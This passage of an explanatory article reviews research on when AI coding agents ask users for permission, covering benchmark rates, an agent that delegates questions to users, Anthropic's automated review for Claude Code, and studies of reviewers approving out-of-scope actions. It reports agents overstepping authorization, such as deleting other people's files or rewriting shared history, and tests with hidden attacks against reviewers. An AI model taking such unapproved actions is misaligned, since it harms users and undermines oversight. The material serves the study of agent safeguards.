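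Three computer science students supplied the reference answers. When most of them would not have acted, the models acted in 20% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. When most would have acted, the models held back in 19% to 29% of cases. The students often disagreed with one another, so these rates are rough.

A high score didn't show that a model's decisions depended on what mattered. A crude keyword rule, written after its author had seen the scenarios, agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

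Every model also asked less often when it had to do the work itself. In 48 of the scenarios, the models received the task and a set of tools instead of a proposed action to judge, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking 47.5% of the time to 4.2%. The task version also left out any mention of permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But a developer who only asks a model what it would do may expect more caution than the finished agent will show.

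When the models did ask, a plain "yes" led to the action after 97.5% of simple permission questions but after only a third of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't specify a time.

The models did far better with written rules. When three of them received policies that settled whether to act or ask, they were right at least 97% of the time, so their mistakes in the other scenarios don't come from a general inability to follow rules.

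### Questions only the user can answer

The strongest support for agents that call on people comes from an experiment on planning and writing. Tang and colleagues built an agent that leads the work and calls on its user much as it would call a software tool. The user first fills in a questionnaire about their abilities, knowledge and what they are willing to authorize. The agent then splits the job into steps and decides whether it or the user is better placed to do each one.

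Of the 32 participants, 16 planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of two similar tasks, one with this agent and one with a chat assistant that used the same language model and tools but left the user to lead. A script checked the travel plans against requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers. Accuracy was 86.7% with the agent and 72.7% with the chat assistant.

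The stories improved too. Twenty independent raters compared them in pairs, and those written with the agent won 61% of their comparisons, against 37% for the others. Story writers also rated their mental effort about 20% lower, while travel planners reported no clear difference.

The agent mostly asked people for preferences, knowledge and choices that only they could supply, such as whether to pay more for comfort. Under the formula, these answers are valuable because the agent can't easily guess them and the person rarely gets them wrong.

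The calls may not explain the whole improvement, because the agent also gave step-by-step guidance and encouragement, and some participants felt carried along by it. The study also did not test whether people catch a harmful action, so it supports asking people for preferences and facts but provides little evidence about permission prompts.

### Automated review instead of prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan.

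The system allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, without review. The reviewing model quickly judges the rest, then reasons at more length about anything that looks suspicious. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

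Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

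These figures are hard to interpret because of how Anthropic selected the sessions. Automated review wasn't yet the default, so the people who used it had chosen it or worked for a company that had. They may have been more experienced than other users or done different work. All of them had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system had flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with automated review. At 6.3% and 2.4%, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the automated ones would have been seriously harmful. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

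The results of the manual sessions may not reflect human judgment either. Many users had standing rules that let almost any command run, so some of the harm may have come from commands that no person reviewed. Automated review does not apply such broad rules.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 hidden attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against its latest models with automated review on. But even without review, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

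The case for automated review is strongest for people who would otherwise approve permission prompts by reflex or turn them off. If a session would otherwise run without permission checks, a reviewer that catches most dangerous commands is a clear improvement. It also isn't subject to fatigue as the session goes on.

### Limits the user never stated

When a permission prompt appears, the user has to decide whether the action is dangerous and whether they want it. The objection to automated review is that a model decides what a person was supposed to authorize. The model can often recognize danger, but it has to infer the user's consent from what they have said so far.

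Anthropic found its system weakest at judging whether a user had agreed to an action. In March 2026, the system missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted (95% interval, about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

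In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers in three products. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved it.

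Across 128 such tasks per product, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the limits in the answer key. Of the 143 actions of this kind, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked, limits unstated | Authorized actions blocked, limits unstated | Out-of-scope actions blocked, limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, limits stated |
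|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74% to 80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

Without the limits, the reviewers blocked authorized actions at least as often as out-of-scope ones, so their sensitivity (d′) was about zero. With the limits, it was roughly 2.5 to 3.5. More capable models didn't reliably help, because they had no access to a rule that nobody had written down.

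Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these actions. The user would at least have known whose files they meant, but would have caught the mistake only by reading a prompt that showed who owned each file. The tasks were deliberately vague about limits, so the miss rates don't describe ordinary work. The added limits came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what most users would write.

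Software can find other kinds of missing fact by itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system for commands such as "python3 setup.py" that don't show what they will do. Caper runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the changes. In tests with harm hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. It can't undo an email or a payment, so it runs commands without network access.

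Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has designed the reviewing model never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. To allow one of these actions, the user has to leave automated review or run the command personally. This leaves the decision to a person, who still has to read what they are approving.

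Asking the user about limits before the work starts may use their attention better than prompting them at every step. When Yang and colleagues' agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. A user can answer "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" in a few seconds, and the answer applies to every later deletion.
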